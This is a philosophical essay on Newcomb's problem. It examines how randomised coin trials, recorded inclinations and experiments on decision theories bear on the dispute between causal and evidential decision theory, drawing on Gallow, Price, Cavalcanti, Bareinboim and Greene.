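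The causal theorist can answer that a randomised trial is *supposed* to remove the correlation under investigation. If researchers assigned people to smoke at random, they would break the link between smoking and a gene that predisposes people to it. Nobody would call the trial irrelevant to ordinary smokers, because it would test whether smokers still got more cancer once the gene could not explain it. In the coin rounds, likewise, the match between act and forecast disappears once dispositions cannot explain it. And since the referee sealed the forecast before the player either tossed a coin or deliberated, it is hard to see how deliberation could affect the forecast if a coin toss could not.

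Sjölander uses a principle called *consistency* that makes part of this reply exact. If an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, everything else stays as it would have been. For about half the players, the coin assigns the act they would have chosen, so by consistency their forecasts and winnings are the same as they would have been without the coin. The other players' results show what happens when people act against their dispositions.

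Consistency is an assumption of the model, though, and the trial does not test it. Deliberate choices might influence earlier forecasts even if coin-settled ones do not. This hypothesis predicts a 99% match when people deliberate and a 50% match when they toss coins, exactly as in the two records. No coin trial could refute it, because a choice settled by a coin is not deliberate in the relevant sense. The causal theorist has good grounds for thinking the hypothesis false, since nobody knows of a mechanism by which deliberation could influence an earlier forecast, and dispositions already explain both records. But these grounds rest on plausibility and simplicity, and they must be strong enough to push the agent's credence in the hypothesis below 1 in 980, the point at which CDT changes its recommendation.

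Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* offers an explanation, on behalf of CDT, of why deliberate one-boxing feels like a way of getting the million. In its example, two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always have the same contents. Both contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw Righty. According to EDT, taking Lefty is worth $90 more than taking Righty. While the agent wavers, each inclination towards Lefty makes it more confident that both boxes contain $100. The agent therefore controls what it is rational to believe about the money, and Gallow thinks people mistake this for control over the money itself. A friend who could see $100 in both boxes would think it wasteful to pay $90 to take Lefty.

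Tossing a coin removes the control over belief. If the coin picks the box, and the predictor is equally likely to have foreseen either choice, people assigned to Lefty and people assigned to Righty will both average $55. An evidentialist can accept these figures and reply that someone who isn't tossing a coin has more evidence and shouldn't ignore it. The trial can't settle that point, since both sides accept all its results.

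The coin rounds are relevant to Glymour and Meek's proposal that causal theorists regard deciding as an intervention. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* revisits the proposal and extends it with causal graphs. The earlier objection was that a predictor that reads dispositions would do no better than chance on people whose decisions were interventions. The coin rounds support this, since the match rate is one-half when acts really are interventions and 99% when players deliberate. An agent with no reason to think it differs from the deliberating players should therefore not regard its decision as a literal intervention.

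### When the matches persist

Suppose instead that all 20 forecasts match the coin. In medicine, a result this strong from a properly randomised trial would count as proof of an effect. If an agent estimates P(f | do(a)) from the trial and puts the match rate at 99%, CDT recommends one-boxing because, on that estimate, the choice affects the forecast.

This conclusion would be right if the predictor had what Gallow calls foreknowledge, a belief caused by the future event it is about. His examples are a time traveller and an oracle whose eyes detect particles from the future. If such an oracle filled the boxes, the player's act would cause the oracle's belief, which would cause the million to be there.

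But an investigator should first look for faults in the trial. The predictor may have written the forecast after the toss, used a trick coin, or known how the random numbers were produced. Many "random" numbers are calculated by a formula from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who has both can work out the whole series in advance. Neal describes a mental version, in which a player takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She does not know the answer until she does the sum, so the choice is random to her, but a predictor that could simulate her thoughts in detail might foresee it. A sufficiently detailed simulation might even include her surroundings and any coin she tosses.

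Neal argues that such a simulation would also change the problem. According to functionalism about consciousness, anything that carries out the right processes has the corresponding experiences, so the simulated player would be conscious and the real player could not tell which of the two she was. If she is the simulated one, she chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, and her choice determines what goes into them. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box in this case, without any influence running backwards in time.

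The investigator can also go wrong in choosing which rounds to count. In an example that Gallow takes from a manuscript by Roberts, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and an oracle truthfully announces that the gift you'll put it on contains the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Gallow rejects the inference. On his graph, Santa's choice and yours jointly determine whether the sticker ends up on the toy, which in turn determines what the oracle announces. If you had put the sticker on the other gift, it would have been on the coal.

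A coin trial would support Gallow if the investigator kept complete records. If a coin places the sticker in 1,000 such cases, the sticker will land on the toy in about 500, and the oracle will announce "toy" in those cases and "coal" in the others. An investigator who keeps only the "toy" announcements will find that the sticker matched the toy every time, even though a fair coin placed it and the toy was already in the box. A predictor that played only in rounds where it foresaw a match could get a perfect score the same way.

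### Implementability

The researcher Abram Demski argues that if the match survives all these checks, an agent that learns by experiment has little alternative but to conclude that its act causes the forecast. He separates a choice into two steps. The agent first settles on a probability for each act, and then one of the acts occurs. His *implementability* assumption is that only those probabilities influence which act occurs. A disposition that leads an agent to give one-boxing a high probability is compatible with this assumption, because it works through the probabilities, but a hidden factor that determined how the agent's coin landed would violate it.

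Demski's argument that CDT and EDT agree relies on several assumptions, and he considers this one the shakiest. He grants that decision problems that violate it are easy to invent. But he suspects that most of them have the wrong causal structure, and that the supposed causes of the act should appear in the graph as its effects.

His reason concerns how an agent would learn the graph. Suppose a hidden factor X decides how the coin lands, and the agent doesn't know this. The agent repeatedly tosses the coin, acts on the result and then looks at X. It finds that X has one value whenever it one-boxed and the other whenever it two-boxed. To the agent, it has varied its act and X has varied too, as would happen if the act caused X. Causes of its act will therefore look like effects to an agent that experiments. Demski thinks an agent that learns from repeated exposure must assume implementability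 to understand its situation at all.

The argument covers fewer cases than this suggests. If a disposition influences deliberate choices but not the coin, it will be uncorrelated with the acts the coin settles, and the agent will correctly conclude that those acts don't cause it. The agent will mistake a cause of the act for an effect only if that cause also controls the experiment. Even then, Demski has shown only what the agent would come to believe about X, and that belief could be mistaken. An outsider who knew how X worked could draw the causal arrow from X to the act and explain all the same observations.

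### Two copies of one agent

One critic of Demski's argument asked about two distant copies of a deterministic agent that receive the same information and must each choose an act. Neither knows yet what it will do, but each should be certain that both will do the same thing. By Demski's reasoning, each should treat the other's act as an effect of its own. They cannot both be right, because the arrows in a causal graph cannot form a loop.

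A coin trial would not help the copies if the "coin" were part of their program. Suppose each copy contains the same random-number formula with the same seed. Each runs the trial and finds that its partner's act matches its own 20 times out of 20. Both results suggest that one copy's act affects the other's, although no signal need have passed between them. If each copy tossed a separate physical coin, their acts would match only about half the time.

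Demski replied that he meant a kind of logical causation, not physical causation, and that by CDT he meant an improved version of the theory that recognises it. The two acts are outputs of a single calculation, so whatever settles its result settles both acts, and each copy should think of itself as controlling the other in this sense. His critic answered that mutual control still looks like a loop. The difficulty is slight for exact copies, because the result of the calculation is a single logical fact that shows up in two places. It is harder to say what controls what when two agents reason similarly but not identically, because their choices are correlated but no single result fixes both.

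Logical causation makes implementability easier to defend, but it changes what the trial can establish. CDT, as most philosophers understand it, recommends taking both boxes because the act has no *physical* influence on the forecast. As the example of the copies shows, an agent can randomise in good faith, find a perfect match and still have no such influence.

### What could explain a genuine match

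That leaves at least three accounts of how a forecast could keep matching an apparently random act.

| Account | How the match arises | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Backward causation | The act produces the earlier forecast | One box |
| Common cause of coin and forecast | Earlier conditions settle how the coin will land, and also settle the forecast | Two boxes |
| Logical dependence | The act and the forecast are results of the same calculation | Two boxes, or one box if logical causes count |

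The most useful further test is to change the source of randomness. If the match disappears when the agent replaces a random-number formula with a physical coin, the predictor was probably running the same calculation. If the match persists with a coin but disappears with a radioactive source, the predictor may have been measuring the conditions that determine how coins land. An investigator could also let several unrelated sources determine the act together. Each time the match persists, any common cause that explains it must control more of the world.

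However, it can always be made to control more. Physicists have met this problem in experiments on pairs of entangled particles, where measurements on one particle are correlated with measurements on its distant partner. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, turns one of these experiments into a game. Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a row of numbered boxes. For every box, each presses a red or a green button, and a marble marked +1 or −1 comes out. The host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes and averages the products separately for the four colour combinations. He then adds the averages for red-red, red-green and green-red, and subtracts the average for green-green.

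If the marbles already have their numbers, and the numbers are uncorrelated with which buttons the players will press, the total cannot exceed 2 on average. For a single pair of boxes, let r and g be the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles, and R and G the numbers on Charlie's. The total is r(R + G) + g(R − G). Each number is +1 or −1, so one bracket is zero and the other is ±2, which makes the total ±2. But quantum mechanics allows an average of 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments routinely exceed the limit of 2.

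Cavalcanti's list of explanations includes backward causation and *superdeterminism*, the hypothesis that a common cause governs both the particles and the experimenters' choices of measurement. Experimenters could base those choices on anything, including fluctuations in the radiation left over from the early universe, so superdeterminism requires an enormous conspiracy. Cavalcanti gives it very low credibility, but he observes that the agent essentially cannot distinguish it from backward causation. Both hypotheses predict the same results, so further rounds cannot change their relative probability.

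The same applies to a Newcomb predictor that foresees every coin toss. The trial can give the agent strong evidence that either its act causes the earlier forecast or something else controls both, but no evidence about how to divide its credence between the two. CDT's recommendation depends on that division, because it favours one box under the first hypothesis and two under the second. With the standard payoffs and a 99% match, CDT recommends one box overall if the first hypothesis is at least about a thousandth as likely as the second. Most agents would probably meet that condition, since both hypotheses are far-fetched. An agent that considered backward causation impossible would take both boxes however many matches it saw.

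Cavalcanti wants to show that CDT goes wrong in a game that physicists could set up. Alice can play and win $1,000,000 if the total exceeds 2.8, or she can decline and take $1,000. He argues that a CDT agent who gives any credence to hypotheses like superdeterminism must expect a total below 2.83, so the host can set the winning threshold at a level where the agent refuses a game that almost everyone wins. With the threshold at 2.8, a credence of about 3.4% in such hypotheses would bring the expected total below it. As it stands, the argument doesn't work, because Alice's prize depends on whether the total exceeds 2.8, not on its expected size. If she gives those hypotheses a credence of 3.4%, her causal expected winnings are still about $966,000, so she should play.

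Changing the stakes restores the conflict. If she could get $990,000 by declining, CDT would recommend declining, although she is confident that people who play end up with $1,000,000. No number of winning games would change this recommendation, because superdeterminism predicted them too. A causal theorist can accept this consequence, as Lewis accepted that two-boxers end up poorer.

To try to learn more, Alice or a Newcomb player could look at the forecast before acting and then do the opposite. Philosophers call this *bilking* and use it to argue against claims of backward causation. If she succeeds, forecasts stop matching acts when players can see them. But her success would override either a common cause or a backward influence, so we can't tell from it which one produced the matches when the forecast was hidden. Cavalcanti's marble boxes rule out this test, since opening a box to look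 destroys the marbles.

### Price's agent-centred account

Price thinks we should understand causation from the standpoint of an agent deciding what to do. On his proposal, one event causally depends on another if an ideally informed agent, deciding whether to bring about the second, would treat it as evidence about the first. So he would not look for a hidden mechanism to settle whether a correlation is backward causation or a mere correlation. If the correlation persists when agents choose at random, agents can use it, and that is enough to call it causal. A player facing a seer who foresees coin tosses should therefore take one box, and CDT, properly understood, recommends the same.

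He argues for this by analogy with chance. Lewis held that a rational person who knows an event's objective chance should match her confidence to it, unless she has information from the future, such as from a reliable crystal ball. Suppose you can bet on either side of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. A trustworthy informant with a crystal ball then tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50. Price argues that, by Lewis's own exception, you should bet on tails, even though the coin is fair and your bet has no apparent influence on it.

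Price then changes the prizes. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads, and you may also take the usual $1,000. According to the crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who relied on the crystal ball rather than the chances in the first game needs a reason to ignore it in this one.

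Price recognises that causal theorists can point to a possible difference between the cases. They can tell a one-boxer who wins the million that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but they can't say anything similar to someone who won by betting on tails, since she would have won nothing by betting on heads. Price replies that the claim about the one-boxer begs the question. If the contents of the box depend on her act in his sense, taking both would have cost her nearly $1,000,000. He allows his opponents to keep the ordinary notion of causation, on which the past never depends on the present. But they must then explain why causation in that sense should guide decisions in such strange cases, and he doubts that they can.

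Price uses the coin trial to decide where he disagrees with CDT. If researchers assigned people to smoke at random, the smokers would be no more likely than the non-smokers to have the cancer gene, so Price agrees with causal theorists that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. For the same reason, he recommends taking both boxes from a realistic predictor that cannot foresee the result of a coin toss.

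That second recommendation needs more support than the first, because deliberate choices do match a realistic predictor's forecasts. Price has to show that a deliberating agent may treat its own act as though it were random. He appeals to agents' authority over their own acts. While deliberating, an agent cannot take its act to be correlated with anything it could find out beforehand, because it could find that out and then act to break the correlation. This argument works for an urge to smoke that the agent can feel, but not obviously for a forecast in a sealed box, which the agent cannot inspect before it chooses.

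Price answers that a correlation with something undiscoverable counts as causal by his standard if it survives deliberation. He adds that it will also survive in the random trial, since following a coin is a special case of deliberation. But a predictor that relies on dispositions predicts correctly for 99% of people who weigh up the options and only half of those who follow a coin. To recommend two-boxing here, Price must hold that a deliberating agent should not treat the 99% figure as evidence about itself. An agent that can examine its own beliefs and desires thoroughly might be entitled to disregard the figure, but the case is weaker for an agent that has hidden tendencies the predictor can detect and knows itself no better than the players in the record did.

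Price admits that random experiments are the best guide but not foolproof, because there may always be a hidden common cause. He also admits that his account ties causation to free will, because it relies on agents seeing their own acts as uncaused while they deliberate. If that view were mistaken, his account would be in doubt too.

### Agents that cannot randomise

A deterministic agent can still take part in a coin trial. Its program can include an instruction to take one box if an outside device shows heads and both if it shows tails. Cavalcanti points out that one can predict a program by running another copy of it with the same inputs. But a predictor that runs a copy before the toss lacks one of those inputs, the result of the toss. The agent needs access to something unpredictable, whether or not its own workings are deterministic.

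Without that access, the agent's only random numbers come from its own calculations. A predictor with a copy of the program can reproduce them, so the act will match the forecast in the trial whether or not the act physically influences the forecast. The agent might never discover why they match. If it suspects that the predictor has a copy, it can ask for a coin, but it cannot rule out a copy by making its internal formula more complicated, because the copy will contain the same formula.

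Some agents may be unable to follow a coin. If an agent reconsiders after each toss and takes whichever boxes it thinks best, its disposition again determines its choice, which the coin was meant to prevent. Someone else could instead override the agent's final movement at random. This would show whether the movement affects the forecast, but not whether the agent's reasoning does, because the agent would still reason as usual and its reasoning would then have no effect on which boxes it took.

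If nobody can randomise the act in any of these ways, the agent has to rely on accidents such as the leaflets and assume that the leaflets reached players independently of what the predictor knew.

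## Recording the inclination before the choice

A plain coin trial mixes players who would have taken one box anyway with players who would have taken both. An investigator can separate them by asking each player, just before the toss, what they are about to do. The referee records the answer, and the coin then determines what the player does. This sorts the results into four groups instead of two, one for each combination of answer and act.

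### The greedy casino

This design comes from research on the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates. On each round she can play the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn more about it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where the usual methods for this problem learn nothing useful.

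The casino has two machines and can predict which one a gambler will pick from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The gamblers do not know that these factors influence them. The casino detects both with sensors and makes the machine the gambler is inclined to pick pay badly. The chances of winning are as follows:

| | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
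| Inclined to play machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Inclined to play machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

Someone who watches the casino floor will see gamblers win 15% of the time on either machine. A state inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random will find that both pay out 30% of the time. Neither set of data gives any reason to prefer one machine, but a gambler who always went against her inclination would win 45% of the time.

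The inclination is useful because it is a proxy for hidden causes. A gambler who notices that she is about to play machine 1 learns something about the drink and the lights, even if she has never thought about either. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose comparing the acts separately for each inclination. The gambler should choose the act *a* that maximises E(Y_a | X = x), the expected payout if she did *a*, given that she is about to do *x*. To estimate this, an experimenter interrupts gamblers just before they act, records what they were about to do, and randomises what they do instead.

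In simulations of 1,000 rounds, a standard learning method won about 150 fewer times than an ideal player who knew the hidden facts. The shortfall dropped to 11 when the method could also use the gambler's inclination, and to about 1 in the version that Bareinboim and colleagues designed, which also started with data on gamblers who chose freely. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the inclination. The researchers also tried payouts for which the two older kinds of data conflict. Gamblers who chose freely won more often on machine 1, by 40% to 15%, while those in a coin trial won slightly more often on machine 2, by 37.5% to 35%. The best strategy is again to go against the inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

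Later work turned this into a general theory. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that the best strategy using the inclination never does worse than the best one ignoring it. The two strategies do equally well if nothing hidden influences both the inclination and the payout. The paper also extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as a shop manager's stock orders, where a computer can check each order against what the manager intended before placing it.

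### The same design with a predictor

The design can also be applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose half the players are inclined to take one box and half to take both. The predictor makes its forecast and the referee seals it. Each player then reports an inclination, and a fair coin determines whether the player takes one box or both. If the predictor reads inclinations with 99% reliability but cannot foresee the coin flip, the game would produce these average winnings.

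| Inclination-reading predictor | Assigned one box | Assigned two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Inclined to two boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The opaque box is full for 99% of the players inclined to one-box and 1% of those inclined to two-box, however the coin lands. Players assigned both boxes get the extra $1,000. A predictor that foresaw the coin's result, and therefore the act itself, 99% of the time would produce a different pattern.

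| Draw-foreseeing predictor | Assigned one box | Assigned two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Inclined to two boxes | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In both tables, players who act on their inclination average $990,000 if they one-box and $11,000 if they take both boxes. People who choose for themselves always act on their inclination, so a record of their choices, however long, cannot distinguish the two predictors. The evidence comes from players whom the coin forces to act against their inclination. If a player inclined to one-box has to take both boxes, the chance that the opaque box is full is 99% with the first predictor and 1% with the second, so a single such round can favour one hypothesis over the other by 99 to 1.

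With the inclination-reading predictor, players with the same inclination do $1,000 better if the coin assigns them both boxes. This comparison supports two-boxing as an act without mixing different kinds of people. But players inclined to one-box are $980,000 better off than players inclined to two-box who perform the same act. With the draw-foreseeing predictor, inclination makes no difference, and one-boxing is associated with a payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing. In that case, CDT's recommendation depends on why the forecasts match the coin, as it did in the plain coin trial.

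Recording the inclination also makes the trial more precise. The plain coin trial needed nearly four million rounds because the opaque box was full for half the players and empty for the rest. Among players with the same inclination, the contents hardly vary, so about 150,000 rounds would give the same precision.

With two acts, an investigator can work out the first table without asking players about their inclinations. In the record of free choices, half the players took one box, and 99% of them found it full. In the coin trial, 50% of the players assigned one box found it full. That 50% is an average over players who would have taken one box anyway and players who would have taken both. If *z* is the proportion of full boxes among those who would have taken both, then 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × *z*, so *z* is 0.01, which gives the $10,000 in the table. With three or more acts there are too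 many unknowns, and Bareinboim and colleagues explain in their 2026 introduction that even unlimited data of both kinds will not generally be enough without further assumptions.

The shortcut relies on Sjölander's principle of consistency, according to which a coin that assigns a player the act they would have chosen anyway changes nothing else. The referee can check part of this by recording inclinations. If the principle holds, players who are inclined to one-box and are assigned one box by the coin should find it full as often as players who freely take one box.

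The finer trial also makes it less plausible that deliberate choices influence earlier forecasts while coin tosses do not. If the forecast depended on a deliberate *act*, it is hard to see why it would follow the inclination of someone whose act was decided by a coin. A defender could reply that forming the inclination, rather than the act, influences the forecast. The trial cannot rule this out, because the coin assigned only the acts.

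### What the inclination is worth

For the same reason, a player who acquires an inclination to one-box might not gain the $980,000 difference. If the predictor responds to the inclination itself, a player who acquires it before the forecast can expect a full box. But the predictor might rely on something that merely accompanies the inclination, such as never having studied philosophy. A philosophy student who talked herself into one-boxing would then still find the box empty.

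The most profitable combination in the first table is to be inclined to take one box and then take both, for an average of $991,000. The coin puts players in this position by surprise, but it is hard to do this on purpose. Bareinboim and colleagues point out in their introduction that people change their minds while deliberating, and they count only the final choice as the inclination. By this definition, someone who plans to feel like a one-boxer and then take both boxes is inclined to take both, so a predictor that reads final inclinations will usually leave her box empty.

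Planning to go against one's inclination can even lead in a circle. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which pressing a button costs a player $1 if a predictor forecast that she would press it, and pays her $1 if it forecast that she would not. If the predictor reads inclinations with 99% accuracy, a player who is inclined to leave the button alone can expect to gain 98 cents by pressing it. But if she decides to press it for that reason, her inclination changes, and she should now leave it alone. Schwarz writes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that, under CDT, a player facing this choice on its own should remain undecided. Gamblers in the casino avoid the circle because the machines respond to drink and lights, which stay the same when a gambler changes her mind.

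### The tickle defence

An EDT agent that does not know its inclination takes one box. If it learns its inclination, and the predictor reads inclinations, only one row of the first table applies. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in either row, so the agent now takes both boxes.

This is the *tickle defence* of EDT. In the earlier smoking example, the tickle was a felt urge to smoke. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a player who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money.

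Newcomb players do not generally feel tickles, but Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. He assumed that the common cause behind the forecast can influence a rational agent's act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. On that assumption, an agent that knows what it believes and wants learns nothing more about the common cause from its act. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, made a similar argument about the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation.

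Even perfect self-knowledge would not help a player whose choice is decided by a coin if the predictor can foresee the toss. She may know her inclination, but the chance of a full box is still 99% given that she one-boxes and 1% given that she two-boxes. The defence works only if the forecast depends on something she can discover about herself before acting.

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide agents that are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong these are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since an agent must identify and weigh the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, leaving aside how well imperfect agents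 can apply them. That is a reasonable project, but it leaves open what a player with limited self-knowledge should do.

### How deliberation could change EDT's answer

Eells and Jeffrey say little about how an agent would acquire the self-knowledge it needs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to model the process and found that it could get stuck.

In Skyrms's model, an agent has a probability for each act it might perform. As it deliberates, it becomes more likely to perform whichever act currently has the higher expected value. The agent also learns about itself, which reduces the *gap* between its probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. Skyrms assumed that this gap is widest when the agent is undecided and closes as the agent becomes certain of either act.

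With the standard payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the gap exceeds 0.1 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 98 points when the agent is evenly undecided and shrinks in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of two-boxing. An undecided agent will then move towards one-boxing until it is about 99.97% sure of taking one box. At that point the gap is 0.1 points and the two acts have equal value. The agent stops there because two-boxing would look better if it became any surer. Only an agent that was already more than about 99.97% sure of two-boxing would end up certain to take both boxes.

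Huttegger thinks this agent stops too soon. The acts may be equally good by its current estimates, but each is still evidence about the forecast, so the agent has more to learn by examining its own attitudes. He replaces Skyrms's assumption about the gap between the two conditional probabilities with one he considers closer to Eells's idea. Under his assumption, the two probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, whether or not the agent is close to a decision, and once they are equal they stay equal.

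The agent may still lean towards one box at first. But the gap keeps shrinking, and once it falls below 0.1 points, two-boxing has the higher expected value. From then on the agent becomes increasingly confident that it will take both boxes. Even if it paused when the acts were tied, any further reduction in the gap would move it towards two-boxing again. Huttegger finds that every plausible version of the process that meets these conditions ends in two-boxing, so EDT and CDT agree. Eells had already answered Skyrms with a model in which agents grow impatient to decide. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, so Eells's model amounts to a new decision theory.

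In one version of Huttegger's model, the agent grows more certain that it will two-box and so becomes convinced that the opaque box is empty. It then takes both boxes, expecting only $1,000. A one-boxer could reasonably ask why anyone would want to deliberate this way. Huttegger could reply that the agent has discovered what kind of chooser it is, and that by this stage leaving the $1,000 would give it no reason to expect a million.

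A more serious problem, which Huttegger accepts, is that the gap may not close. Deliberation can cycle without producing information, or the predictor may know more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover. He says an agent acts with *integrity* if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it considers correct. EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent suspects that something else influences its choice. He thinks such an agent is in an uncomfortable position whichever theory it follows. If it follows CDT, it takes both boxes but cannot believe that its own reasons fully determine what it does.

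Huttegger notes that EDT can recommend two-boxing even if the gap doesn't close completely. With the standard payoffs, however, the gap must shrink from 98 percentage points to less than 0.1, so self-knowledge has to remove about 99.9% of it. If the clear box held $100,000, a gap of just under 10 points would be small enough, so the argument is far more convincing for some versions of the problem than for the usual one. A player who has seen the predictor succeed with 99% of earlier players, many of whom presumably also thought they knew their own minds, has some reason to doubt that her introspection is good enough.

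Frank Ramsey made a stronger claim, that an agent's present choice is never evidence *for that agent* about the past. Price's appeal to agents' authority over their own acts is similar. If Ramsey was right, EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem even without tickles. One argument for his view concerns a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. Her past lapses are evidence that she will give in again, but they are no reason to do so. The argument requires that, while she deliberates, the question of what she will do is the same as the question of what she should do. Schwarz and Ahmed both reject this requirement. Schwarz argues that the two questions differ, at least while she is still deliberating and whenever she doubts her own rationality. Likewise, supposing that a reliable predictor forecast one-boxing makes it probable that a player will take one box, but gives her no reason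 to do so.

### Whether the record captures what the predictor reads

All of this depends on access to the right inclination. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) treats the ability to run experiments of this kind as something a researcher must state explicitly, because a quantity can be clearly defined mathematically even if no available experiment could measure it. The payout for people who were about to do one thing and did another is such a quantity if nobody can find out what they were about to do. Some players may not have an inclination they could report until the moment they act.

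*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward (2022)* illustrates the practical requirements with a driver named Doc and a computer in his steering wheel. The computer senses which way Doc is about to turn and then decides which way the car will go. The method assumes that the road conditions stay the same in the meantime and that the computer senses Doc's choice accurately. In Newcomb's problem, the first assumption holds because the referee seals the forecast, so it cannot change. The second is harder to satisfy, because a player may misjudge her own inclination, and being asked about it may lead her to reconsider.

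Players may also answer carelessly if they know that a coin will overrule them. The referee could give them a reason to be accurate by tossing the coin in only some rounds and making them carry out their stated choice in the rest. To test whether asking the question changes people's minds, the referee could skip it for a random selection of players who choose freely, and check whether they take one box as often as the others.

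Errors of this kind weaken the causal conclusion less than they weaken the tickle defence. Suppose the predictor reads a deeper disposition with 99% reliability. Players who choose freely always act on this disposition, but the inclination they report matches it only 90% of the time. Among those who report an inclination to one-box, the opaque box is full in 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, of rounds. The coin trial then gives these averages.

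| Reported inclination | Assigned one box | Assigned two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| Two boxes | $108,000 | $109,000 |

The inclination now appears to matter less than the disposition really does, but two-boxing still earns exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing in each row. The coin is unrelated to the disposition, so errors in the reports cannot make the act appear to influence the forecast.

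For a player who chooses freely, the same errors restore the conflict between EDT and CDT. Suppose she reports an inclination to one-box. If she then takes one box, her disposition was to one-box and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. If she takes both, her disposition was to two-box and the chance is 1%. Her act is as informative as it was without the report, so EDT again values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. For the tickle defence to work, she would have to identify her deeper disposition before acting, and the predictor may be better at that than she is.

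## Choosing what to vary: the act, the policy or the decision theory

In the trials so far, a coin determined the act after the referee had sealed the forecast. An investigator could instead vary something earlier, such as how players make decisions. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is fundamentally about this choice of independent variable, the thing an experimenter changes to see what follows.

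Greene wants decision theorists to judge a way of deciding by its results, as researchers judge a drug, instead of deriving it from axioms. Their experiments are thought experiments, so they deduce the results from the description of a problem, but they still have to say what they vary and what they hold fixed. Greene takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied a game in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if both name the same side of a coin. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which works half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

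### Three experiments

Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday a rich psychologist offers you $1,000. He tells you that the previous Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. Accepting corresponds to taking both boxes.

Suppose an experimenter varies the act. She holds Friday's deposit fixed, along with everything else that Monday's choice cannot affect, and changes only whether you accept. Accepting leaves you $1,000 richer whatever your balance is.

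She could instead vary the decision theory. This experiment has to begin before Friday, because a person's decision theory can affect what the psychologist predicts. She gives some people a theory under which they should refuse and others one under which they should accept, and the psychologist then makes his predictions. The refusers typically end up with $1,000,000 and the accepters with $1,000.

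Greene also describes an experiment for evidential theorists, which records what people do and compares their average winnings without controlling for the deposit. The refusers are again far richer. This experiment shows only a correlation, but Greene doesn't expect evidential theorists to mind, since they deny that rational choice depends on causes.

The last two experiments give different answers if players can see into both boxes before they choose. A player who has seen the contents learns nothing more about them from her own act, so the evidential experimenter should compare players who saw the same thing. Among those players, two-boxers get $1,000 more. But people whose theory tells them to leave the $1,000 even when they see that the other box is full will usually find it full, so the experiment on theories still favours one-boxing.

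Greene's other test is the smoking case, in which one condition causes both smoking and cancer. He assumes that neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition. Both causal experiments then show that giving up smoking deprives her of some pleasure without preventing cancer. The correlational experiment favours giving up unless the tickle defence works, and Greene counts this against the experiment.

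| What the experimenter does | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the act, holding the forecast fixed | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Varies the decision theory, letting the predictor respond | One box | One box | Smoke |
| Records acts and winnings, leaving the forecast uncontrolled | One box | Two boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |

### Two effects in the same players

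The experiments on acts and on theories can both be right because they measure different effects. Suppose a referee randomly teaches people with no opinion about Newcomb's problem either a theory that recommends one box or a theory that recommends two. The predictor identifies which theory each person learned with 99% reliability. Those who learned to one-box average $990,000 and those who learned to two-box average $11,000, so the effect of the lesson is $979,000. If a coin then overrode their choices, as in the trial that recorded inclinations, two-boxing would again earn $1,000 more among players who had the same lesson.

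In the causal graph from the first section, the lesson sets the disposition, which has arrows to both the act and the forecast. The coin sets the act, which has no arrow to the forecast.

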